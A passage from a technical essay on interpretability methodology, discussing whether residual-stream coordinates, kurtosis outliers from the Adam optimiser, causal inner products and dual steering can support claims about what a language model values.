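Measurement theorists argued longer over whether the type of a scale should restrict which statistics people compute. Stevens held that averages are improper for ordinal numbers, let alone for numbers that serve only as labels. In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord replied with a story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A professor sells shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that such a low mean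 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The professor protests that one cannot add football numbers. The statistician answers that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

In 1993 the statisticians Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson went further, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They described a party at which guests received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived. When the host announced that 126 had won, one guest treated the number as a label by comparing it with her ticket. She then treated it as a count, remarking that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room. Another guest, with number 56, used only the order when he realised that he had come too early to win. Velleman and Wilkinson argued that the scale type depends on the question someone asks and on what else is known, and that rules about permissible statistics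 would stop analysts from finding structure they had not expected.

Both criticisms count against a rule that bans computing certain numbers, but they count less against a rule about which conclusions to draw. Lord's statistician asked whether the machine had handed out shirt numbers fairly. Taking an average was the right way to answer that, because the question was about the numbers as printed, and renumbering the shirts would have destroyed the evidence. The average would not have shown that first-year students play worse football. Similarly, there is nothing wrong with computing Karasan's component count or listing the ten largest coordinates. The result is a fact about one set of weights, and it is a mistake to report it as a fact about what the model values.

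Velleman and Wilkinson's point does limit the strict view. If the changes a claim must survive depend on the question, then keeping outputs the same is the right standard only for questions about outputs. Someone may instead want to know what training produced, which is one particular set of weights. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the geometry of those weights is a fact about them. But they ask anyone who generalises from that geometry to show that it stays the same when training is repeated from different random starting points. They say researchers rarely do this.

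## The view that the trained network's own coordinates carry meaning

Training produces one set of weights, and engineers make any rotated copies afterward. If the training process depended on the coordinates, the coordinates may hold traces of what the network learned, and a test that allows every rotation would discard those traces. Suppose a researcher found a model's preference for helpful tasks concentrated in ten of 5,376 coordinates. A random rotation would almost never produce such a pattern, so it needs an explanation, but under the strict view we would ignore it.

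### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is a set of axes for recording a vector. Researchers call a basis privileged if something in the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions. This gives a reason to expect that individual coordinates mean something.

The clearest cause is a nonlinear function that acts on one coordinate at a time. ReLU, a common example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again, so the result depends on the axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) compares networks that differ only in whether they apply tanh to each coordinate or use a close relative of tanh with no special axes. It traces the emergence of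 nearly discrete representations to the coordinate-wise version.

Even on the strict view, the neuron axes inside a feed-forward block carry meaning, because the nonlinear step means that a general rotation would change the outputs. The changes that keep the outputs the same are mainly renumberings and rescalings of single neurons. A claim that some neuron responds to requests for help with crimes survives these changes, though the neuron's number may change.

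### Heavy tails in the residual stream

The individual coordinates of a standard transformer's residual stream should have no special meaning, since the stream can be rotated without changing any output. A feature would then line up with a coordinate only by chance. In a stream of d numbers, it would contribute about 1/√d of its size to a typical coordinate, or 1.4% when d is 5,376. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times larger than those in any other.

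At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. They measured how far the coordinates stood out by their kurtosis,

Kurt(h) = average of (hᵢ − h̄)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − h̄)²]²

where the averages run over the coordinates of one activation and h̄ is their mean. The fourth power makes the figure very sensitive to extreme values, or heavy tails. For numbers from a Gaussian (normal) distribution it is 3. That is the right baseline for a stream without privileged axes, because the coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like Gaussian draws, and sums of Gaussian draws are Gaussian too. If 1,279 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and one more has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates and brings the figure back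 to about 3. A kurtosis above 3 therefore reveals privileged axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not exclude them, since the features themselves might be Gaussian.

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point, and the kurtosis was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

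They suspected LayerNorm of causing the heavy tails, but replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain left performance unchanged and the tails at least as heavy. They also considered rounding. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But rotating the whole trained model changed its prediction error by much less than starting training from a different random point does.

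Elhage and colleagues next trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these learned as well as the ordinary model. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, while heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished in those coordinates too, so the outliers seemed to require many layers working in the same axes. They suspected that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, caused the outliers, but did not claim to have proved it.

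### How the optimiser produces the outliers

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of each weight's effect on the error. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the first gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it points 27 degrees away from the line of the gradient. If the axes were rotated so that one lay along the gradient, Adam's first step would follow that line exactly. Rotating the axes can therefore change the model that Adam produces, but not the one that gradient descent produces.

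Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made the comparison while keeping Adam's speed. Their variant rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. In a 130-million-weight version of GPT-2, ordinary Adam gave a kurtosis of 140 and the rotated variant 3.0, with nearly equal prediction quality. These models had a single normalisation gain for all coordinates and a modified attention step. Restoring separate gains raised the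 kurtosis to 381 even with the rotated optimiser, and restoring ordinary attention raised it to 323. So Adam is only one cause of the outliers.

The same holds in larger models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, replaced Adam in most of a 1.4-billion-weight model with Muon, an optimiser whose steps rotate with the coordinates. To remove the outliers, they also had to use a single normalisation gain and add a matrix after the token vectors. With all three changes, the excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,819 under standard training, and the average score on ten benchmarks was almost the same (41.4 compared with 41.5). A language model can evidently work without these privileged axes.

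### Axes that matter to training may not matter to values

An optimiser can treat an axis differently from the others even if that axis has nothing to do with what the model prefers. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input, and they conjecture that these coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature of it. A coordinate with the same value for every task cannot separate the tasks a model likes from those it dislikes. *S2D* (2026), which reviews the evidence, also treats the extreme magnitudes as by-products of optimisation, though it holds that the dominant directions in the weights do carry meaning. The question is still open, since Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the outlier coordinates align with features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to break activations down into a few features each.

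Outliers can also distort numbers that pass the strict test. If two activations of length 36 are at right angles, adding 100 to both along a third direction perpendicular to them raises their cosine from 0 to 0.89, and no rotation changes that value. Their lengths rise from 36 to 106, so a push that was 6% of the average activation length is now 2%. Gilg and colleagues stated their steering strengths as percentages of this average. If training gave two models different outliers, equal percentages need not mean equally strong pushes relative to the rest of the activation. Differences between average activations avoid the problem because a shared component cancels.

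### Reading features from the signs of single coordinates

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the boldest claim for the standard axes. It proposes that each coordinate of the residual stream works as a separate binary register, with its sign encoding content and its size encoding confidence.

Nalagatla ran every token in a model's vocabulary through the model on its own and recorded the sign of each coordinate at one layer. He then took 50 example words for each of 175 categories, such as animals, professions and emotions, and measured how well each coordinate's sign separated a category's words from the whole vocabulary. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random member of the category scores above a random non-member, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, a coordinate that is positive for 90% of the animal words and 30% of the whole vocabulary has an AUC of (1 + 0.9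 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8. Coordinates with an AUC of at least 0.75 go on the category's list with their expected signs, and a new token's score is the share of listed coordinates on which its sign matches the expected one.

In four language models with 4 to 32 billion weights, these scores had average AUCs of 0.975 to 0.993. The best single coordinate for a category averaged 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained networks tested the same way. A trained linear probe did only slightly better than counting signs.

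The signs also affected the output. Nalagatla flipped all the signs on a category's list at a late layer while the model ran. In 18 of 20 tests, the model's scores for words in that category fell by 5 to 24 points, while flipping the same number of random signs lowered them by at most 4.3. Flipping a few coordinates had no effect, and the scores began to fall only when roughly 200 to 500 were flipped.

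These results show that the signs hold a great deal of information, but not that the standard axes are special. Nalagatla did not repeat the procedure after a random rotation, and there is good reason to think that sign counting would still work. In a randomly rotated basis, two activations at an angle θ have matching signs on an average share 1 − θ/180° of the coordinates, which is two thirds at 60 degrees and half at 90 degrees. With 2,560 coordinates, chance moves the share by only about one percentage point, so sign counting would easily distinguish these two angles along almost any axes. The comparison with untrained networks shows that training creates the categories, but not that it places them on the axes.

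Nalagatla argues that the probe confirms that the axes carry meaning, because 99.9% of its weights on the more informative coordinates had the sign that the coordinate's own behaviour predicted. But a probe in almost any basis will tend to give positive weight to coordinates that are higher for members of the category. He also found that pairs of signs share less than 0.006 bits of information on average, which he takes as evidence that the coordinates are independent. The signs of two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.1 would share only about 0.003 bits, and 2,560 coordinates form more than three million pairs, so weak dependencies could add up.

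In one model, each feature he found without example words used about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates, far from one coordinate per feature. The coordinates used also hardly overlapped from one layer to another. One of the models belongs to the Gemma 3 family, whose output gains block most rotations of the stream. If such gains made coordinates easier to read, Gemma's single coordinates should have separated the categories well, but they did so least clearly of the four models. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because the models differ in many other ways, including vocabulary size.

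None of the 175 categories concerned what a model prefers. A model could recognise "joy" as an emotion word whether or not it rates joyful outcomes highly.

### Choosing a rotation by a criterion

The axes can differ from those in which the weights are stored. One can search for a rotation that maximizes some measure of clarity. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) does this for single neurons with a method called ROTATE.

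A neuron in a feed-forward block has weight vectors through which it reads from the stream and another through which it writes to it. Multiplying such a vector w by the matrix U, which turns activations into token scores, gives one number per token, z = wU. Avrahamy and colleagues observed that these numbers tend to have high kurtosis when the neuron stands for one coherent concept, because a few related tokens get very large scores. Many neurons mix several concepts. ROTATE therefore looks for a rotated vector v that minimises

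−λ · log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets how much the kurtosis counts. The cosine term keeps v close to the original neuron. After each search, the method masks the tokens that contributed most and starts again, so that it finds another concept. Fifty rounds give up to fifty directions per weight vector.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model describe the directions associated with each neuron and write texts to match each description. For 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the layer, the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly than neutral texts did. The range for directions from sparse autoencoders was 33% to 49%. When they removed one direction from a neuron's output weights, the tokens linked to that direction became 87% to 90% less frequent in text decoded from the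 neuron. Removing a different direction made those tokens slightly more frequent.

ROTATE uses the same statistic as the Anthropic study, kurtosis, but rotating the stream doesn't change ROTATE's results. Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis over the coordinates of the stream, so a rotation can change it from 74 to 3. Avrahamy and colleagues compute it over tokens. Rotating the stream rotates w and U together, so every token score stays the same, as does the cosine between w and v. A rotated copy of the model therefore has the same best directions, in rotated form. Tokens are a privileged basis even on the strict view, because swapping the scores for "yes" and "no" would change the model's output.

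This defence holds only if the final gains, which multiply the stream just before U, always count as part of U. Engineers can store those gains separately or merge them into U without changing any output, but the product wU differs between the two, so the criterion would not otherwise be invariant.

An invariant criterion also has to pick out something real. Avrahamy and colleagues tried FastICA, an older algorithm that also extracts directions one at a time by how far they are from Gaussian, and it did no better than chance. In *KurTail*, Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues use kurtosis for the opposite purpose, choosing rotations that reduce outliers so that a model can run on four-bit numbers. The choice of rotation can therefore make the same model's coordinates look more or less distinctive, so the reason for using a criterion matters as much as its invariance.

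The approach suggests a way to restate some claims that depend on the choice of coordinates. The claim that some rotation puts a given preference in a single coordinate is invariant but empty, since a rotation can line up any single vector with an axis. The claim that one rotation makes a thousand different features depend on ten coordinates each is also invariant, and it could easily be false. A finding about a network's own axes would be more informative in the second form. ROTATE has not yet provided such evidence for values, because it examined randomly chosen neurons and did not look for preferences.

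### Directions that the architecture is said to require

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that some structure follows from the architecture, whatever the optimiser does. Some parts of a transformer pass information on only through matrices. If such a part reads a feature from an activation h, the reading is w·h for some fixed vector w. The activations from two contexts with the same reading can then differ only in directions that do not change w·h. They conclude that the information about the feature lies in a fixed subspace shared by all contexts, or in a single direction if the feature has two values.

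Here "invariant" means the same across contexts, not across coordinate systems, so the theorem does not support the standard axes. It determines a probe w for reading the feature, but not which displacement in activation space corresponds to that probe. With w = (1, 0), the activations (3, 0), (3, 5) and (3, −2) all give a reading of 3. The relevant part of each can be described as 3 × (1, 0), but 3 × (1, 1) gives the same reading, with a different remainder. Choosing (1, 0) because it is perpendicular to the directions that leave the reading unchanged requires an inner product. The argument also assumes that the feature is linearly readable.

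Their experiment tests whether that assumption has to hold. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced the usual matrix at the output with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs from other random starts, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe worked too. So linear structure can arise without a linear readout, but it doesn't have to. A preference that the model uses only through nonlinear steps might also have no direction that a probe can find.

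Saurez and colleagues also tested whether the activation for a word such as "France" points the same way as those for phrases that merely imply it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The task closest to values used six emotions. In Llama-3-8B, the emotion words aligned best with sentences expressing the same emotion in about 90% of attention heads, and the best single head classified 52% of the sentences correctly without training, compared with 17% for guessing. This task concerns emotions in a text, not the model's own preferences. If they took the head outputs before the writing matrix, as is common, the cosines behind these figures also fail the strict test, because each head's outputs can be stretched at that point without changing what the network computes.

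### One trained model or many

The strongest argument for using a network's own coordinates does not depend on any of these methods: people deploy one particular trained model, and whoever monitors it needs facts about that model. Even if the coordinates are as arbitrary as office phone extensions, a list of them that reliably indicates an unwanted preference is useful as long as the weights stay the same. If engineers rotate the model, they can convert the list into a direction in the new coordinates.

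Yao and colleagues can accept all of this. They object only when someone treats such a finding as more than a fact about one trained network without showing that it recurs in new training runs.

A comparison between training runs has to allow for the same feature appearing in different neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer often learns essentially the same features in independent runs, but the random starting weights determine which neuron gets which feature. "Neuron 841 tracks flattery" would then be false in a second run even if "one neuron tracks flattery" were true in both. The study examines how to build asymmetries into a network so that training assigns features to neurons consistently, which would give the neuron numbers some meaning across runs.

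Nalagatla found that signs are readable in four models, but this may be true along almost any axes. He did not train any model twice. Comparing a preference vector's coordinates with those of random rotations of the same vector would show whether the preference lines up with that one model's axes more than chance allows. Repeated training would take more compute, but only it can show whether the preference would line up with the axes again. None of the studies in this debate has applied either check to a model's preferences.

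## The view that lengths and angles should come from how the network uses its activations

The strict test allows several inner products in the residual stream and gives no reason to choose one over another. The axes that training favours may be unrelated to the model's preferences. A third position derives lengths and angles from how the network uses its activations. The last layer turns an activation into probabilities for the next token, so two activations should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. Two directions should count as perpendicular if moving along one doesn't change what the other controls.

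Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch introduced this position in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), where they argued that the ordinary inner product has no special standing at the last layer. They have since developed the position with several co-workers.

### A symmetry of the output layer

After the final normalisation, the model has a context vector λ, which summarises the text so far. It also stores a token vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns their products into probabilities:

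P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_z exp(λ·γ_z)

where the sum runs over all tokens z. Now multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix A and every token vector by its inverse transpose. Each product λ·γ stays the same, by the same cancellation as for queries and keys, and so does every probability. Context vectors therefore change like steering vectors, and token vectors like probes. Adding one fixed vector to all the token vectors has no effect either, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Only differences between token vectors matter.

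The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch conclude that the objective cannot determine an inner product, and they see no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines between token vectors to mean anything.

In a real network, A cannot be just any matrix because the final normalisation rules out most stretches, but merging the final gains into the token vectors is still possible. Merging a gain of 3 triples the corresponding coordinate in every token vector and divides it by 3 in every context vector, which changes the cosines between token vectors.

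### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product by adding a principle about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Male versus female and English versus French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

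Each concept W has a direction u_W among the token vectors, such as the common direction of "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Under softmax, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ_queen − γ_king). A clean steering vector s_W must raise these log-odds without changing those of any separable concept Z, so s_W·u_W > 0 and s_W·u_Z = 0.

Any inner product on token vectors has the form uᵀMv for some symmetric matrix M. If the inner product is causal, then u_WᵀMu_Z = 0, so the vector Mu_W meets both conditions for s_W. When there are enough separable concepts to span the space, no other direction meets them. M thus converts a direction among token vectors into a steering vector. This conversion is the step that needs an inner product.

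Estimating M from concepts one by one would require thousands of them. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the token vectors, the assumption is s_WᵀΣs_Z = 0, or u_WᵀMΣMu_Z = 0. Setting M = Σ⁻¹ turns this into u_WᵀΣ⁻¹u_Z = 0, which is the orthogonality they wanted. They prove that if any causal inner product exists, and d mutually separable concepts span the d-dimensional space, then

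⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

is one. Using it amounts to whitening the vocabulary, which means rescaling the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles.

Other inner products are also causal. Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal leaves d numbers free, one for the length of each concept. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so setting M to Σ⁻¹ is a convention. The theory therefore supports a cosine of 0 between separable concepts better than it supports a cosine of 0.3 between related ones.

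A causal inner product may also fail to exist. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model uses more independent concepts than it has dimensions, such as three concepts in a plane, no inner product can make them all perpendicular.

### A four-word example

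Suppose a vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional token vectors: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The gender direction is (2, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] and Σ⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 5],

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by the language direction gives (0, 4), and the product of (2, 0) with (0, 4) is 0. The two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product, and each has length 2, so the four words form a square.

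Merging a final gain of 3 into the first coordinate moves the words to (0, 0), (6, 0), (3, 1) and (9, 1). The ordinary cosine between gender and language rises to 0.95, an angle of 18 degrees. The new inverse covariance, [1/9, −1/3; −1/3, 5], sends the new language direction (3, 1) to (0, 4), whose dot product with the gender direction (6, 0) is again 0. Other angles measured with the inverse covariance are also unchanged. For example, the diagonal from "king" to "reine" makes 45 degrees with the gender direction both before and after the merge.

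The general reason is short. If all token vectors change by a matrix B, the covariance becomes BΣBᵀ, and

(Bu)ᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹(Bv) = uᵀBᵀB⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹B⁻¹Bv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional representations. They chose 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capital letters and pairs of languages, and used 4 to 63 pairs of single-token words for each.

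For each concept, they averaged the differences over all pairs but one, then projected the remaining pair's difference onto that average. These held-out pairs aligned with the average direction much better than 100,000 random pairs of words did. The only exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary inner product gave similar results, with some oddities, such as putting the direction from common to rare words close to many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the ordinary inner product did not follow the concepts' meanings at all, but the causal one still did. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular under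 the ordinary inner product, even though training does not single it out.

The researchers then steered the model by multiplying the gender direction by Σ⁻¹ and adding the result to the context vector for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the largest steering strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. The change in those log-odds is proportional to the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between "King" and "king", so this second result restates the right angle in terms of outputs and adds little independent evidence.

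### Distance as a difference between predictions

The most probable next word may be neither of the two being compared, so the log-odds between them do not determine what a model will output. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the whole predicted distribution. It measures the distance from one context vector to another by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the first vector's predicted distribution, P, to the second's, Q. This is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over tokens y drawn from P. It is 0 when the predictions are identical, and it depends on their order. From a 50/50 prediction to a 90/10 one it is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37.

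Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula. Then

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = ψ(λ′) − ψ(λ) − ∇ψ(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

The gradient ∇ψ(λ) equals the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues call this the dual map and write it φ(λ). If the model gives "king" 70% and "queen" 30%, then φ(λ) is 0.7γ_king + 0.3γ_queen. So each prediction corresponds to two vectors, the context vector λ and the average token vector φ(λ).

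A straight line in one set of coordinates, λ or φ, is generally curved in the other, so the midpoint between two captions depends on which set is used. For "a black dog" and "a white dog", the midpoint in λ favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, which suit both captions. The midpoint in φ is an even mixture of the two predictions, giving some pictures of black dogs and some of white dogs.

For small changes, the divergence depends on Σ_λ, the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. The causal inner product of 2023 is the special case where every token is equally likely, because Σ_λ then equals the ordinary covariance Σ. Real predictions are much more concentrated, and the angles change as the predictions change.

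On this account, two concepts have an angle only in a given context, and an example with three words shows how much that angle can vary. Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0) and "roi" at (0, 1). Under Σ_λ⁻¹, the cosine between the steps from "king" to the other two is 0.5 when all three words are equally probable, 0.11 when "king" has 80% and the others 10% each, and 0.82 when "king" has 10% and the others 45% each.

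### Adding a probe where it belongs

The usual way to steer with a probe β is to add it to the context vector, λ + tβ, which mixes two kinds of vector. Dual steering adds it to the average token vector instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Under a change of coordinates, φ and β both transform by A⁻ᵀ, so the sum does too, for every invertible A. Yao and colleagues proved that no rule that uses the probe alone converts probes into steering vectors under all such changes. Dual steering is consistent with this proof because it also uses the token vectors and the current prediction.

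The theorem behind the method has two parts. Suppose that the probe gives the probability of a concept W exactly, for every context vector:

P(W = 1 | λ) = s(β·λ + b), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If λ̂ minimises KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) among the context vectors λ with probe score β·λ = c, then φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t. To see this, note that the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to the set of vectors with score c, so it is a multiple of β.

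The other part says that the method leaves everything else as undisturbed as possible. It needs a further assumption, that the vocabulary splits into pairs that differ only in the concept, plus neutral words, and that the odds within every pair are the same. Suppose that after "He is my" the model gives "father" 60%, "mother" 20% and "friend" 20%. Reversing the gender odds from 3:1 to 1:3 should give 20%, 60% and 20%. The pair keeps its total of 80%, and "friend" is unaffected. Under the assumption, the divergence separates into two terms:

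KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ · KL(concept) + KL(everything else)

where m₀ is the total probability of the pairs before steering. The concept term is constant once the probe's score is fixed, so minimising the whole divergence also minimises the change in everything else. With the arguments of the divergence reversed, m₀ becomes the total after steering. The minimum can then be lowered by draining probability from the pairs into unrelated words, and Park, Nief and colleagues see this leakage when they add vectors to λ directly.

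### Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

The language experiments used Gemma-3-4B and the first 256 tokens of each of 10,000 web texts. The researchers kept contexts in which the three most likely next words were all on one side of a concept and together had at least 70% of the probability. The concepts were verb endings and English versus French, with more than 300 word pairs in total. MetaCLIP-2 matches captions with pictures, so a caption supplies the context vector and pictures take the place of tokens. The concepts for this model included dog versus cat and carrot versus broccoli.

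In both models, the researchers applied ordinary and dual steering until the target side of the concept reached 99.99% of the pairs' probability. Dual steering had smaller side effects on all three measures they used. It better preserved the pairs' total probability, kept the rest of the distribution closer to the original, and changed the ranking within the rest of the distribution less.

Two examples show the leakage. In the first, Gemma had to continue a sentence about what it costs US taxpayers "to build and". Steering the verb towards the third person should move probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering shifted much of that probability to the word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly to "maintains". In the second, ordinary steering of MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog on "a photo of one cat" made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result for part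 of the way.

Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well as dual steering, notably when the vector was a difference between average context vectors. Such a difference is a displacement, so adding it to λ is legitimate. The researchers also used it as a probe for dual steering, which brings back the mismatch the method was meant to remove. Their algorithm also departs from the theory by adding 0.005 to each diagonal entry of Σ_λ, because the matrix has no usable inverse when a prediction concentrates on a few words. The added term uses the ordinary inner product, so it would have a different effect in stretched coordinates.

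The assumption about the probe failed too. At the same probe score, steered contexts usually had a lower probability of the concept than natural ones. Dual steering still had fewer side effects, but the theorem does not guarantee this for these probes.

### When "honesty and helpfulness are orthogonal" describes the model

Suppose that honesty and helpfulness each had a clear direction among the token vectors. Merging the final gains could change an ordinary cosine of 0 between them, but not a causal inner product of 0. The causal inner product of 0 also implies that pushing the context vector along Σ⁻¹u_honesty leaves the log-odds between more and less helpful words unchanged. An experiment could refute this prediction, so the claim is about the model, provided it specifies the inner product and the layer. In the 2026 version, it must also specify the contexts.

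The directions are difficult to find. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, note that the method requires pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept, and that it is unclear what these pairs would be for sycophancy or truthfulness. "Honest" and "dishonest" refer to honesty, but a model can rate honesty highly without using either word.

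Forced-choice questions don't solve the problem, even though their answers are single tokens. When a model must reply "A" or "B", its choice depends on λ·(γ_A − γ_B), which every change of coordinates preserves. But the direction γ_A − γ_B is the same whether the options concern honesty, helpfulness or pets. Earlier layers compute λ differently for different values, and the geometry of the token vectors does not describe that computation.

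### The objection that almost everything is orthogonal

Golechha and colleagues make a more basic objection, that right angles under whitening reveal very little. They mainly criticize *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025), a sequel to the 2023 work. That paper applies whitening to categories within categories and predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

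Golechha and colleagues ran the published code on other word lists. In a list of emotions, joy was roughly perpendicular to sadness, though they expected the two to point in opposite directions. A list of nonsense categories, such as one made up of "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", showed the same right angles. So did an untrained model with random token vectors.

They give two reasons. First, in a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Second, whitening spreads the token vectors out further. If the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening spaces them perfectly evenly, whatever the model has learned.

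Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens, a to f, which can be treated as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". If the vector for bleggs is the average (a + b + c)/3, its dot product with the step from blegg to lant is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the predicted right angle appears even though the categories are made up. The result requires the average, but the paper writes the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, about eight per dimension in LLaMA-2, so whitening can only approximate the effect.

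Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers built the vectors. In the comments on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had also used the mammal words to build the "animal" direction, and asked why the plots for random categories should have looked different. Lee and colleagues explain that a comparison with random parents does not settle the matter either. If "mammal" is perpendicular to a random vector r of the same length, the cosine between r and the step from r to "mammal" is automatically −0.71, so the control fails for a geometric reason unrelated to animals.

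The best reply available to Park, Choe and Veitch is their test with held-out pairs. Chance can explain near-orthogonality in high dimensions, but not alignment. In a random vocabulary, the step from "actor" to "actress" would not tend to follow a direction estimated from other pairs. In LLaMA-2, held-out pairs did follow such directions for 26 of 27 concepts.

They can also point out that related concepts were not perpendicular, with verb forms in one cluster and language pairs in another. This is weaker evidence, because the word lists overlap. The steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" share a word, which gives them a cosine of 0.5 even if all three token vectors are perpendicular. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a more demanding control. It takes small trees of 15 related concepts and reassigns the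 vectors at random within each tree, to test whether it matters which concept has which vector.

Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. But even with an agreed inner product, the claim can be true of almost any two directions. We would then learn no more about the model from finding that honesty and helpfulness are orthogonal than from finding the same of honesty and an unrelated concept. A cosine well away from 0 would be more informative, though its exact size depends on the convention M = Σ⁻¹.

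### From the last layer to the middle ones

All these results concern vectors that feed directly into a softmax. Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify claims about earlier layers, and Park and his co-workers leave those layers to future research in both of their papers. But researchers read most value directions from the middle of the network. Gilg and colleagues, for example, steered Gemma-3-27B at layer 23, dozens of layers before the output.

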